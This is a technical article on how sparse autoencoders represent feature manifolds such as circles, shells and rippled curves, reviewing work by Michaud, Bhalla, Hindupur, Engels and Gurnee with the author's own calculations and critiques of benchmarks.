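In the other experiment, the points fill a shell between radius 0.5 and radius 2. With both ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, the curves flatten quickly, at about $2d$ latents for a manifold with embedding dimension $d$. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath infer from this that the autoencoders probably learned a signed basis. They call the result "arguably our most important observation", because a manifold that needs only $2d$ latents would not use up a dictionary's latents.

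In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah gave a theoretical reason to expect varying radii in real networks. He proposed calling a representation linear if features combine by addition and a more intense feature is the same vector scaled up. Under this definition, a feature can have several dimensions, but each point on its manifold lies on a ray, and the whole manifold shrinks to a single point as the feature fades. A hollow sphere would then require a feature that is always present at the same intensity. Engels and colleagues saw radial variation in a language model. However, the range from 0.5 to 2 was not measured in any network, and Olah says he is not at all confident that his definitions will last.

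### Why a varying radius could stop the tiling

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath report the plateau but do not derive it. The explanation here is a calculation, and they did not test it.

The L1 penalty still favors tiling when the radius varies. If a point moves twice as far from the origin, the code with the smallest penalty uses the same latents with doubled activations, so the sum of activations scales with the radius. If the radius is uniform between 0.5 and 2, its mean is 1.25. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the finest tiling of a two-dimensional shell would then lower the penalty by 0.034 relative to a signed basis, compared with 0.027 on the hollow circle.

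The encoder limits how much adding latents can help, because a ReLU latent with any positive threshold fires over a wider arc at larger radii. The latent fires when $r\cos u$ exceeds its threshold $\tau$, where $r$ is the radius of the point and $u$ is its angle from the latent's encoder direction. With $\tau = 0.4$, the latent fires within 37° of its direction at radius 0.5 and within 78° at radius 2. Raising the threshold to 1.6 would keep it within 37° at radius 2, but it would then never fire on points with a radius below 1.6.

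The activation strength is also wrong. A point at radius 2 needs four times the activation of a point at radius 0.5 in the same direction, but with encoder weights of length 1 and $\tau = 0.4$, the latent's activations on its own axis are 1.6 and 0.1, a ratio of 16.

Both problems disappear when the bias is zero, since the activation is then proportional to the radius. But a latent with zero bias fires on exactly half of the circle, and latents of this kind cannot improve on a signed basis. Suppose that latents with encoder weights $w_j$ and unit decoder directions $v_j$ reconstruct every point $x$ of a shell in $d$ dimensions exactly. Subtracting the reconstruction of $-x$ from that of $x$ gives

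$$\sum_j (w_j \cdot x)\, v_j = 2x \quad \text{for every } x, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \sum_j w_j\cdot v_j = 2d$$

Each $v_j$ has length 1, so the lengths of the encoder weights must add up to at least $2d$. If all directions are equally likely, a latent's mean activation is proportional to the length of its encoder weights. The mean penalty is therefore lowest when the lengths add up to exactly $2d$. A signed basis reaches this minimum with $2d$ latents whose weights have length 1, so adding more latents cannot lower the penalty further.

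It takes at least $2d$ latents with zero bias to reconstruct the shell exactly. The reconstructions of $x$ and $-x$ must sum to zero, which is possible only if the latents come in opposing groups, with at least two latents on each axis. So the loss should fall until there are $2d$ latents and then stay flat, as it does in the experiments.

This argument does not cover dictionaries with small nonzero biases, which might reduce the loss a little further, or autoencoders that tolerate some error. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath write that their autoencoders "do not discover" solutions with many latents, but such solutions could still exist.

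The experiments also provide little evidence about moderate variation in radius. With radii between 0.9 and 1.1, for example, a threshold of 0.7 gives arcs that reach 39° at the inner edge and 50° at the outer edge, and tiling might still help. Testing shells of increasing thickness would show where the behavior changes.

A JumpReLU latent leaves activations above its threshold unchanged, so it can have the right strength at every radius, but it still fires on a wider arc at larger radii. The JumpReLU curves flatten in the same place, which suggests that the changing arc alone is enough to prevent tiling.

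The JumpReLU autoencoders were trained with a tanh penalty with scale $c = 0.1$ and weight 1. In its usual form, this penalty is $\tanh(0.1 f)$ for an activation $f$, which gives 0.0997 at $f = 1$ and 0.197 at $f = 2$. At these activations, it is almost the same as an L1 penalty with weight 0.1. The experiment therefore tests a different activation function but not a penalty on the number of active latents, which could favor tiling more strongly.

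### TopK autoencoders

A TopK encoder without biases ranks its latents by $w_j\cdot x$. Doubling the radius doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so with $k=1$ the winning latent depends only on the angle, and its activation grows in proportion to the radius. A TopK autoencoder could therefore tile a shell as easily as a hollow circle, with each latent covering the same sector at every radius.

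On a two-dimensional shell with radius distributed uniformly between 0.5 and 2, the mean squared error with $k=1$ would be about 0.32 for 4 latents, 0.087 for 8 and 0.010 for 24, so it should not plateau at four latents. With $k=2$, four latents at right angles reconstruct the whole shell exactly, so further latents would not help.

Training TopK autoencoders with $k=1$ on the shell and plotting $L(n)$ would be a direct test, but there appears to be no published experiment of this kind. The closest is probably the benchmark by Bhalla and colleagues, whose TopK encoder has no bias. It includes flat disks, where the radius varies, and circles, where it does not. Both have embedding dimension 2, so comparing them would isolate the effect of varying the radius. But the dictionary always has 512 latents, so the benchmark doesn't show the effect of adding more. The smallest budget is 3, which the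 autoencoder has to divide among four active shapes.

### What each encoder assumes about concepts

*Projecting Assumptions* argues that every encoder assumes a shape for concepts, which the paper derives from how the encoder works. The difference between ReLU and TopK encoders is one example. An encoder computes a list of scores and then replaces it with the nearest list in some allowed set. ReLU allows any list without negative entries, and TopK also requires that at most $k$ entries be above zero. The allowed set determines where in activation space a latent can fire.

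For ReLU and JumpReLU latents, a flat boundary must separate each concept from all the others. For TopK latents, each concept must occupy its own angular sector, according to *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025). TopK also assumes that every concept needs the same number of latents, since $k$ is fixed.

The paper tests the ReLU assumption with six round clusters of points in a plane. Their centres are spaced 60° apart around the origin, alternately at distances 1 and 3 from it. Each inner cluster lies inside the triangle formed by the three outer ones, so any half-plane that contains it also contains at least one outer cluster. Each autoencoder had 128 latents.

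Latents were scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that fall in the cluster) with recall (the share of the cluster on which it fires). In ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, some latents reached an F1 of 1 on the outer cluster, but none exceeded 0.5 on the inner one. A latent that fires on a half-plane containing an inner cluster and its two outer neighbours scores exactly 0.5, because its recall is 1 but its precision is only a third. Latents fail to isolate inner clusters for the same reason they fail to tile a shell, because a threshold low enough to include a point near the origin also includes points farther out at other angles.

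TopK did somewhat poorly on both kinds of cluster, which is surprising because the six clusters are easy to separate by angle. This result does not show that competition by angle fails, however. The experimenters tested only values of $k$ between 4 and 64, although two active latents can be enough in a plane. They did not try $k=1$, which would give the cleanest sectors. F1 also falls when several latents share one cluster, because each has low recall.

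A separate experiment tested the assumption about equal dimensions. It trained autoencoders with 512 latents on five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters had equal total variance but filled subspaces of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK autoencoder used the same number of latents on every cluster, and its error on a cluster fell below 20% of the variance only once $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. For the six-dimensional cluster, that happened at $k=8$. The other architectures used more latents on the higher-dimensional clusters. These clusters are filled clouds, and 512 latents are far too few to tile even the six-dimensional one finely. The gain that the calculation predicts for TopK with $k=1$ therefore comes quickly only on low-dimensional manifolds.

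### SpaDE, an encoder based on distance

Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder. Each latent has a prototype $w_i$, which is a point in activation space instead of a direction. The encoder measures the squared distance from the input to every prototype and computes

$$z = \mathrm{Sparsemax}\left(-\lambda \lVert x - w_i\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a learned scale, not the weight of a penalty. The scores are never positive, so sparsemax raises them all by the same amount and sets any that are still negative to zero, choosing the amount so that the activations add up to 1. For example, with $\lambda = 1$ and three prototypes at squared distances 0.1, 0.4 and 1.5 from the input, the activations are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. The number of active latents can vary from input to input.

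During training, SpaDE's penalty $\sum_i z_i\lVert x - w_i\rVert^2$ pulls active prototypes towards the data. Because its encoder uses distances, a latent can fire on a nearby cluster without firing on a distant one at a similar angle. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on the inner and outer clusters. In the five-cluster experiment, the number of active latents matched the cluster dimensions almost perfectly under one parameter setting.

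SpaDE would still tile the manifold, though, and Hindupur and colleagues attribute its success largely to this ability. On a shell, its latents would probably have to cover the radius as well as the angle, since a prototype at radius 0.5 is a poor match for a point at radius 2. Three prototypes at the corners of a large triangle could reproduce a two-dimensional shell exactly, but the distance penalty discourages such remote prototypes. The number of latents should therefore grow faster on the shell than on the hollow circle, the reverse of what happened with ReLU. *Projecting Assumptions* does not include this test, but it does warn that SpaDE latents can become too specialized. In its six-cluster experiment, SpaDE split one cluster into two parts.

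Its experiments also cover only mutually exclusive concepts, so each input belongs to one cluster. Bhalla and colleagues prove that if an input is instead the sum of points from two manifolds, prototypes that cover the data lie near the sums and away from either manifold. For two circles of radius 1 in perpendicular planes, every prototype is at a distance of about 1 from both circles. In a trial on Llama 3.1 8B, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, whereas the direction-based autoencoders explained at least 84%.

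### Ripples

A plateau at $2d$ latents is reassuring only if $d$ is small, and Olah suggested that $d$ could be large even for a simple variable. Neighbouring points on a manifold are nearly parallel, but a network may need to tell them apart more sharply than a plain circle allows. It could do so by bending the manifold through extra dimensions. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath call these bends ripples.

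A curve with ripples can be written down directly. For an angle $\theta$, take the point

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos 2\theta,\ \sin 2\theta\right)$$

This curve is still a closed loop with one parameter, and every point is at distance 1 from the origin. But its embedding dimension is 4 instead of 2, and adding $\cos 3\theta$, $\sin 3\theta$ and so on would raise it further. Measured from the origin, two points that are 20° apart on the plain circle are about 31° apart here.

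Olah warns that a manifold may look clean in the few directions where the data vary most, while what looks like noise in the other directions is partly due to its geometry. If the variation in those other directions is small, a researcher could see a circle, expect a plateau at four latents, and be wrong about the number of dimensions.

Ripples could also make tiling possible again when the radius varies. This also comes from a calculation. On a plain circle, a latent with zero bias fires over a 180° arc. On the rippled curve, a latent with encoder weights $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ has a score proportional to $\cos\theta + \cos 2\theta$, which is positive only within 60° of $\theta = 0$. Scaling the curve does not change the sign of the score, so the latent fires on the same 120° arc at every radius. With more ripples, the arc can be shorter. The proof that extra latents do not help assumed that the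 data are spread equally over all directions of their flat space, which is not true of a thin curve in four dimensions.

The incentive to tile is also stronger for this curve. A signed basis needs eight latents, and their activations sum to 1.80 on average, compared with 1.27 for the plain circle. The minimum sum is still 1, and the curve has only one parameter to tile.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath say they are unsure how ripples would affect scaling, and none of the manifolds they planted has ripples. Planting this curve with radii between 0.5 and 2 would show whether the loss flattens at eight latents or keeps falling.

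## What happens when many manifolds are added together?

In the examples so far, the dictionary had only one circle, segment or sphere to learn. In a language model, many features are present at once and the autoencoder receives only their sum, so it also has to separate the shapes' contributions. Bhalla and colleagues tested this with 48 planted shapes, four of them active on every input. They report that the outcome depends on the sparsity budget, but some of their findings are hard to reconcile with how they built the test.

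### Two circles, one at a time

Engels and colleagues had earlier trained an autoencoder with 64 latents on two circles. Each point had ten coordinates. One circle lay in the plane of the first two coordinates, the other in the plane of the third and fourth, and the remaining six were always zero. Each point fell on one circle or the other with equal probability, at a random angle. They used the same training settings as for their single circle.

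The latents that still fired after training had decoder directions that lay almost exactly in one plane or the other. Engels and colleagues then sorted these directions into two groups by the angles between them. The groups matched the two planes, and each group alone reconstructed its circle almost exactly.

This is encouraging, but the task was easy because the two circles were never added together, so a latent that pointed partly out of its circle's plane would have added error on the points where it fired. If both circles had been present on every input, an L1 penalty would have favored latents that mix the planes. The sum of one point from each circle lies at distance 1.41 from the origin, so a single latent pointing straight at it needs an activation of 1.41, while latents that tile the two circles separately need activations of about 2 in total. But mixed latents have to cover every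 combination of positions. With one latent every 20°, that takes 18 × 18 = 324 latents instead of 36, so 64 would not have been enough. Mixed latents are also of little use when the two circles rarely occur together.

### The benchmark

Researchers have planted large numbers of directions more often than large numbers of manifolds. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features with correlations and hierarchies in *SynthSAEBench*, but each feature is a single direction. Bhalla and colleagues planted eight types of shape, with six variants of each.

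| Type | Embedding dimension | How the six variants still differ after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Segment | 1 | they don't |
| Circle | 2 | they don't |
| Flat disk | 2 | they don't |
| Sphere | 3 | they don't |
| Helix | 3 | pitch |
| Möbius strip (a band with a half twist) | 3 | relative width |
| Swiss roll (a sheet rolled into a spiral) | 3 | length and height of the sheet |
| Torus (the surface of a doughnut) | 4 | ratio of the two radii |

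Each 128-dimensional sample is the sum of four of these shapes, plus noise. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.00001, so any sizeable error comes from the autoencoder.

Bhalla and colleagues estimated the centre and size of each shape from 50,000 points before rescaling it. Without rescaling, the outer edge of the largest Swiss roll is about 14 units from the origin, while the smallest circle has a radius of 0.5. Because the training loss adds up absolute errors, misplacing a point on that edge by 4% of its distance from the origin would add about as much to the loss as leaving out the circle altogether.

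The rescaling also makes variants identical if they differ only in size. The six circles become one circle in six orientations, and the same happens to the spheres, disks and segments. The 48 instances therefore contain at most 28 different shapes.

Bhalla and colleagues trained a separate TopK autoencoder with 512 latents for each budget $k$ of 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 14, 16, 20 and 25, using 2 million samples. The encoder has no bias, and the decoder has no shift. An extra loss term pushes latents to fire if they haven't fired for a whole batch. For evaluation, they generated another million samples and stored each shape's true contribution so they could score every shape separately.

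### Capture, shattering and dilution

By the definition that Bhalla and colleagues give, an autoencoder captures a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ at precision $\varepsilon$ if there is a fixed set $S$ of latents, no larger than the embedding dimension, such that

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, v_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } \mathcal{M}$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$ and $v_i$ is its decoder direction. The set must be small, and the same set must work everywhere on the manifold.

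If the autoencoder uses more latents than this, it can tile the manifold in two ways. In shattering, different regions activate nearly disjoint sets of latents, typically one latent per region. The number of latents then depends on how large the manifold is compared with one tile. In dilution, several latents fire at every point and neighbouring points share most of them, but no group as small as the embedding dimension accounts for the whole manifold. The total is often ten times the embedding dimension. For example, 12 latents shatter a circle if each covers its own 30° arc, but dilute it if each fires on half the circle, so that six are active at every point.

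Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the worst outcome for interpretability. A latent in a shattered manifold marks one region, and the latents that capture a manifold form a set of coordinates for it, whereas the latents of a diluted manifold do neither. The paper also defines the three outcomes in terms of couplings, which measure whether two latents fire together more or less often than expected from the rest of the dictionary. Couplings are mostly positive under capture, mostly negative under shattering and mixed under dilution.

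No autoencoder in the benchmark can meet the definition of capture with a small $\varepsilon$ for any of the 48 manifolds, because activations cannot be negative. The points of a centred shape average to zero, but $k$ latents in independent directions can only reach points on one side of the origin. Two latents could rebuild the single circle only with the help of the learned shift. The shift can't do this when there are many manifolds, because it applies to every input and any given circle is absent from eleven inputs out of twelve. The closest an autoencoder can come is a signed basis, which has twice as many latents as the definition allows.

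### Three measurements

The main score is the restricted $R^2$, which tests the definition of capture. Bhalla and colleagues compute it for each manifold as follows.

1. Take all evaluation samples in which the manifold is active and run them through the autoencoder.
2. Find the decoder direction that explains the most variance in the manifold's true contributions. Remove the part that it explains, choose the next direction from what is left, and continue until there are $n$ latents.
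3. Set the activations of all other latents to zero and decode.
4. Compare the result $\hat{m}$ with the true contribution $m$, where $\bar{m}$ is the mean contribution:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert m - \hat{m}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert m - \bar{m}\rVert^2}$$

They let $n$ range from two below the embedding dimension to two above it. A value near 1 when $n$ equals the embedding dimension would indicate capture.

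Support size is the number of latents that fire on at least 10% of the manifold's points. Before counting, Bhalla and colleagues discard the weakest tenth of each latent's activations and ignore latents that fire on fewer than 30 points. The 10% threshold excludes latents that belong to other shapes, because any other given shape is present in only 3 out of 47 samples that contain the manifold, or 6.4%.

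Receptive-field spread measures how much of the manifold one latent responds to. It is the average distance between the points where the latent fires, divided by the average distance between all points on the manifold. The reported value is the median over the latents in the support. A value near 0 means each latent covers a small patch, and a value near 1 means each latent fires all over the manifold.

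For reference, the table shows what these measurements would give for dictionaries whose structure is obvious. The values are calculated for a single circle without interference from other shapes.

| Dictionary | Active latents per point | Restricted $R^2$ with 2 latents | Support size | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 latents, signed basis | 2 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 4 latents, separate 90° arcs | 1 | 0.41 | 4 | 0.36 |
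| 8 latents, separate 45° arcs | 1 | 0.24 | 8 | 0.18 |
| 12 latents, separate 30° arcs | 1 | 0.16 | 0 | none |
| 12 latents, overlapping half-circles | 6 | 0.28 | 12 | 0.67 |

The signed basis reconstructs the circle perfectly but scores only 0.50. The procedure first picks two latents at right angles, which reproduce only the positive half of each axis. The opposite latents then explain no further variance, so the procedure does not favor them even at $n=4$. No pair of latents could score above 0.75 on a circle without a shift.

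Support size can miss a shattered manifold. When 12 latents tile the circle, each fires on 8.3% of the points, which is below the threshold, so the count drops to zero. The benchmark has 512 latents, or about 11 per manifold, so the same could easily happen there to a cleanly shattered manifold. Spread alone does not distinguish the signed basis from the diluted circle, so it has to be read together with support size.

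### What happens as the budget grows

Bhalla and colleagues report that the restricted $R^2$ peaks near $k=4$ and is lower on both sides. They tested only one budget below 4.

They describe three regimes. At low budgets, several manifolds share the same latents, and each manifold is scattered across unrelated groups. At intermediate budgets, a compact set of latents spans each manifold's subspace. At high budgets, many redundant latents fire at every point, so the support grows and individual latents lose their specificity. They track this transition by measuring support size and spread, averaged over all shape types.

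The low-budget regime does not match the definition of shattering very well, because a latent that several manifolds share is not selective for one region of one manifold. The order of the regimes also varies between accounts. In the benchmark, dilution occurs at the highest budgets, above those where capture occurs. Goodfire describes dilution as conceptually between shattering and compact capture, which makes sense if the regimes are ranked by how much the points share latents, but not if they are ranked by budget.

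The peak at $k=4$ is harder to explain. The four active shapes span 10.5 dimensions on average, so capture as defined should need a budget of at least about 10. A budget of 4 allows about one latent per shape. With one active latent, the autoencoder can rebuild a centred segment exactly, but for any other shape in the benchmark it can only produce points on a few rays.

The restricted $R^2$ could instead peak at a low budget because coarse shattering scores better than dilution, without any compact group spanning the manifold. In the calculated values, four latents that each cover a quarter of the circle score 0.41, and the diluted circle scores 0.28. This explanation would also fit the couplings, where the groups of latents are clearest at budgets of 8 to 16. Bhalla and colleagues do not explain why the two results point to different budgets. Scoring the same autoencoders again, with opposite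 latents counted as one, should show which budget comes closest to capture.

### Is there any superposition?

The benchmark is not in superposition, because the embedding dimensions of its shapes add up to at most 126, and superposition would require more than 128. One variant of each type takes up 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 21 dimensions, and there are six variants. The segment counts as one dimension, as in a similar benchmark in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026). The torus may take up three dimensions instead of four, because the formula printed for it resembles that of an ordinary doughnut, which fits into three dimensions. The total would then be 120.

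This means that a perfect solution exists. The 126 planted axes are linearly independent, though not at right angles to one another, so a linear encoder can read every coordinate of every shape without interference. A signed basis built on these axes needs 252 latents, about half of the dictionary. Four active tori need 16 active latents, the most of any combination, so a one-layer TopK autoencoder with $k=16$ or above could rebuild every sample almost exactly and represent each manifold with a clean signed basis. With $k=14$, it would still succeed on all but about one sample in 400.

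Dilution at those budgets is therefore not a result of too little space. There are several more likely causes.

- The loss rewards accurate reconstruction and does not favor a compact solution over a redundant one that is equally accurate.
- A signed basis would leave 260 latents silent, and the extra term in the loss pushes silent latents to fire.
- The perfect encoder may be hard to learn. With only two spare dimensions, its weights would typically have to be about seven times as long as the decoder directions in order to cancel the overlaps between shapes.

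A simpler encoder, whose weights equal the decoder directions, would pick up interference. A point on another shape typically adds about 0.09 to a latent's score, and three other shapes together add about 0.15, compared with a typical coordinate of 0.7 on a circle. In practice the trained autoencoders may therefore face much the same difficulty as they would in superposition. The experiment can't separate this cause from the other two.

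Later benchmarks are more crowded. *Structuring Sparsity* and *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) both plant 128 shapes in 128 dimensions, half of them segments and half curved. Giving each shape its own dimensions would take at least 192, since every curved shape needs two or more. When *Structuring Sparsity* scores an ordinary autoencoder on a shape, it still counts only as many latents as the shape's embedding dimension, which again puts a signed basis at a disadvantage.

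### The subspace theorem

A theorem by Bhalla and colleagues assumes that the dictionary contains $k$ directions that span exactly the manifold's subspace, where $k$ is the embedding dimension and not the budget. It also assumes that the largest overlap between dictionary directions, called the coherence $\mu$, is below $1/(2k-1)$. If both conditions hold and the reconstruction error is at most $\lambda$, an idealised search captures the manifold to within an error proportional to $\lambda$.

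The limit on $\mu$ comes from a short argument. Every point on the manifold is a combination of the $k$ directions, and $c$ is the size of its largest coefficient. The latent with that coefficient has an overlap of at least $c - (k-1)c\mu$ with the point, because each of the other $k-1$ directions can subtract at most $c\mu$. A latent outside the group has an overlap of at most $kc\mu$. The latent inside the group is therefore sure to win if

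$$1 - (k-1)\mu > k\mu, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

The idealised search, orthogonal matching pursuit, picks the latent with the largest overlap, subtracts the best fit and repeats on the remainder. The remainder is still a combination of the same $k$ directions, so the search picks only latents from that group. The guarantee weakens as $\mu$ approaches the limit, because the bound on the error contains the factor $1/(1-(2k-1)\mu)$, which is 10 for a circle in a dictionary with $\mu = 0.3$.

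A trained encoder computes all its scores at once, so it can pick the wrong latents where the idealised search would pick the right ones. Suppose a circle has latents A and B along its two axes, and a third latent C, which belongs to another shape, has an overlap of 0.1 with A and none with B. At 5° on the circle, the scores are 0.996 for A, 0.087 for B and 0.0996 for C. A TopK encoder with a budget of two, whose weights equal the decoder directions, picks A and C. The search picks A and subtracts it, which leaves a remainder that overlaps only with B, so it picks B next. This problem occurs near every axis of the circle, because one of the two coordinates passes through zero there. Training can adjust the encoder weights to cancel some of these overlaps, but not all of them in a crowded dictionary.

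The search can also use negative coefficients, which a sparse autoencoder cannot. An autoencoder needs a signed basis instead, and the theorem doesn't cover that basis because opposite latents have an overlap of 1.

The theorem also does not apply to most of the benchmark's shapes. The limit on $\mu$ is 1/5 for a shape with embedding dimension 3 and 1/7 for one with dimension 4, and shapes of these two dimensions make up 30 of the 48 instances. Even if the dictionary contained exactly the planted axes, roughly 180 of the 7,755 pairs of axes from different shapes would have an overlap above 1/5, because the shapes are randomly oriented. Choosing other axes within each subspace might remove some of these overlaps but is very unlikely to remove them all.

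The condition cannot be met for a sum of four shapes that span ten dimensions. It would require $\mu < 1/19$, or about 0.053, but by the Welch bound, any 512 directions in 128 dimensions include two that overlap by at least 0.077. The theorem therefore guarantees capture only for a manifold on its own, and only when the dictionary already contains the right directions. It does not show that training will find them.

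### Dictionaries of points

SpaDE rebuilds an input as a weighted average of its prototypes, so its dictionary consists of points instead of directions. For such a dictionary, Bhalla and colleagues use a different definition of capture, which requires every active prototype to lie within $\varepsilon$ of the manifold and every point on the manifold to have an active prototype within $\varepsilon$.

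A dictionary of points works well for a single circle, but not for a sum of two. If one circle is at angle $\alpha$ and the other, in a perpendicular plane, is at angle $\beta$, the autoencoder receives

$$(\cos\alpha,\ \sin\alpha,\ \cos\beta,\ \sin\beta)$$

As the two angles vary, these points form a torus. A prototype for $\alpha = 0°$ and $\beta = 0°$ sits at $(1, 0, 1, 0)$. The nearest point on the first circle is $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, at distance 1.

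Bhalla and colleagues prove their lemma for any two manifolds in perpendicular subspaces. If the prototypes capture the joint shape at precision $\varepsilon$, each prototype is at least $r - \varepsilon$ away from the first manifold, where $r$ is the shortest distance between the second manifold and the origin. A prototype near the joint shape has a component close to some point on the second manifold. That component is at least $r - \varepsilon$ long, and nothing on the first manifold can cancel it because the subspaces are perpendicular.

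Every prototype therefore describes a combination of positions, and no group of prototypes represents the first circle alone. The number of combinations also grows quickly. With one prototype every 20°, one circle needs 18 prototypes and a sum of four circles needs 104,976. Directional latents could tile the four circles separately, using only 72 latents.

The active prototypes may not identify the combination. For example, the average of $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,1)$ is $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, which is also the average of $(1,0,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$. The two angles are equal at each point in the first pair and differ by 90° at each point in the second. The average is 0.71 from the centre of each circle, so it is not on the torus.

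A dictionary of directions avoids this problem because its contributions add up. Switching off all latents outside the first circle's plane leaves the first circle's contribution, regardless of the second circle's. For this reason, Bhalla and colleagues concentrate on direction-based autoencoders. Additivity makes the separation possible, but an L1 penalty can still favor latents that mix the two circles, as the calculation for circles that always occur together shows.

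The lemma gives no useful bound when the second manifold passes through the origin, as a centred segment or disk does, because $r$ is then zero. It also assumes that both manifolds are always present. In the data of Engels and colleagues, each point lies on only one circle, so prototypes could sit on the circles. Even for sums, a dictionary of points could separate the manifolds if it had several groups of prototypes, with the weights in each group summing to 1. Bhalla and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it to future work.

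## Do dictionaries trained on real language models tile manifolds too?

Researchers cannot choose the shape of a feature in a trained language model, but they can control the variable it represents by choosing the text. For example, they can vary the temperature stated in a prompt and plot each latent's activation against it. This shows which temperatures each latent responds to, but researchers can only estimate the shape that those temperatures form inside the model, usually by averaging over many prompts.

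Tests of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku found latents that each cover a limited range of values. The best-known example is the days of the week, but newer evidence suggests that the model itself stores them as seven separate states, in which case one latent per day would be correct.

### Nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues chose nine concepts and, for each one, wrote or collected texts that differ mainly in that concept. They recorded a language model's activation vector at layer 19 on the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each text.

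| Concept | Apparent shape | Number of texts | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | bowl (hue runs around it) | about 900 | a color's hex code |
| Temperature | line | 150 | degrees Fahrenheit outside |
| Age | line | 99 | a person's age in years |
| Geography | tree | about 4,000 | coordinates and their country |
| Day of the week | circle | 420 | a time and a day |
| Year | helix | 199 | a date |
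| Formality | line | 1,000 | sentences from an existing dataset |
| Sentence length | line | 5,000 | WikiText |
| Political bias | one continuous dimension | varies | texts extended with GPT-5 |

To check whether the model uses these shapes, they divided a variable's range into 5 to 10 bins, averaged the activations in each bin, and connected neighboring averages with straight lines. They then moved one prompt's activation along this path and recorded the model's next-word probabilities. For temperature, the probabilities of seven words from "freezing" to "burning" shifted smoothly along the path.

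They trained five families of autoencoder (L1, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on 500 million tokens. BatchTopK applies the sparsity budget to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. Matryoshka autoencoders nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and most had 64, 128 or 256 active at a time. The main analysis covers only the 16 of the 25 listed autoencoders that explain more than 85% of the variance.

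The restricted $R^2$ again measures how well a few latents can reconstruct a concept. Its average over concepts and architectures rises as latents are added, and levels off when their number is well above the embedding dimension. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that these autoencoders dilute the manifolds.

This conclusion is tentative because the score puts a clean signed basis at a disadvantage, as in the planted benchmark, and the average hides differences between concepts. A line, for example, may well behave differently from a tree.

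The score is also harder to interpret without planted data, because other things vary along with the concept. The time also varies across the 420 texts about days. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) used similar prompts on the same model and found that clock time has its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the plane of the days. So two latents that captured the circle of days perfectly would still miss the variation due to time, and the score would rise further when other latents captured it.

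### Years and days, latent by latent

The clearest evidence of tiling comes from tuning curves, which show how strongly a single latent responds at each value of a variable. For the years, Bhalla and colleagues plotted the curves of the ten most important latents in each autoencoder. The curves are smooth, local and overlapping. In most autoencoders, some latents respond to the last digit of the year, so they fire once every ten years, and others carry information about the decade.

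A latent for years ending in 7 fires on about 20 separate years out of the 199, rather than on one interval. Ten latents for the last digit and twenty for the decade could together identify any of the 199 years, whereas one-year intervals would take 199 latents. If one turn of the helix is a decade, a last-digit latent covers one side of the helix from top to bottom.

The last-digit latents may have a simpler explanation. Llama 3's tokenizer splits numbers into groups of at most three digits, so 1987 becomes 198 and 7. The activation is recorded at the last token, 7. The latents may therefore respond mainly to that token, in which case they would exist even if the model had no helix.

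To map the space around the day activations, Bhalla and colleagues sampled points in the three dimensions where those activations vary most, ran the points through each autoencoder, and colored each point by its most active latent. Different latents were most active for different days. The borders between their regions were angular for TopK and flat for L1, as Hindupur and colleagues had predicted from the encoders. But coloring by the single most active latent always produces a clean partition, even if five latents are active at every point, so the map cannot distinguish shattering from dilution.

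### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed study concerns the length of the current line, a variable that the text never states. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, so predicting the next token requires detecting when a line is full. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

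They analyzed the model with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that works on several layers at once, with 10 million latents. The activations of ten of these latents rise and fall smoothly with the number of characters since the last line break. For example, one is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. For most counts, two latents are active at a time, and the ranges get wider as the count grows.

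Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each of the 150 counts and found that the averages form a twisting curve that takes six dimensions to capture 95% of its variance. The curve has the ripples that Olah had predicted. It could easily be mistaken for a straight line, because a linear regression on the activations after layer 1 predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. The ten latents alone reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks near each decoder direction.

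The paper explains the extra dimensions as a compromise. Fitting 150 distinguishable positions on a single ray would require either very long vectors or very small gaps, and giving each position its own dimension would waste space. A rippled curve in a few dimensions keeps the vectors at similar lengths and still separates different counts. In a simulation, 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere settled into a similar rippled curve when each attracted its close neighbors and repelled all others.

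Two causal tests support this account. Compared with deleting random directions, deleting the main directions of the curve from one early layer substantially hurt the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. In the other test, the researchers took a prompt that had reached 42 characters and replaced the activation for its count with the average activation for a different count, in three early layers and on the last two tokens. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Both tests act on the whole subspace, so they show that the model uses the curve but not that it uses the ten latents as separate units.

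Gurnee and colleagues treat the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. They describe the count either by which latents are active and how strongly, or by a position on the curve, with distance from the origin representing the model's confidence.

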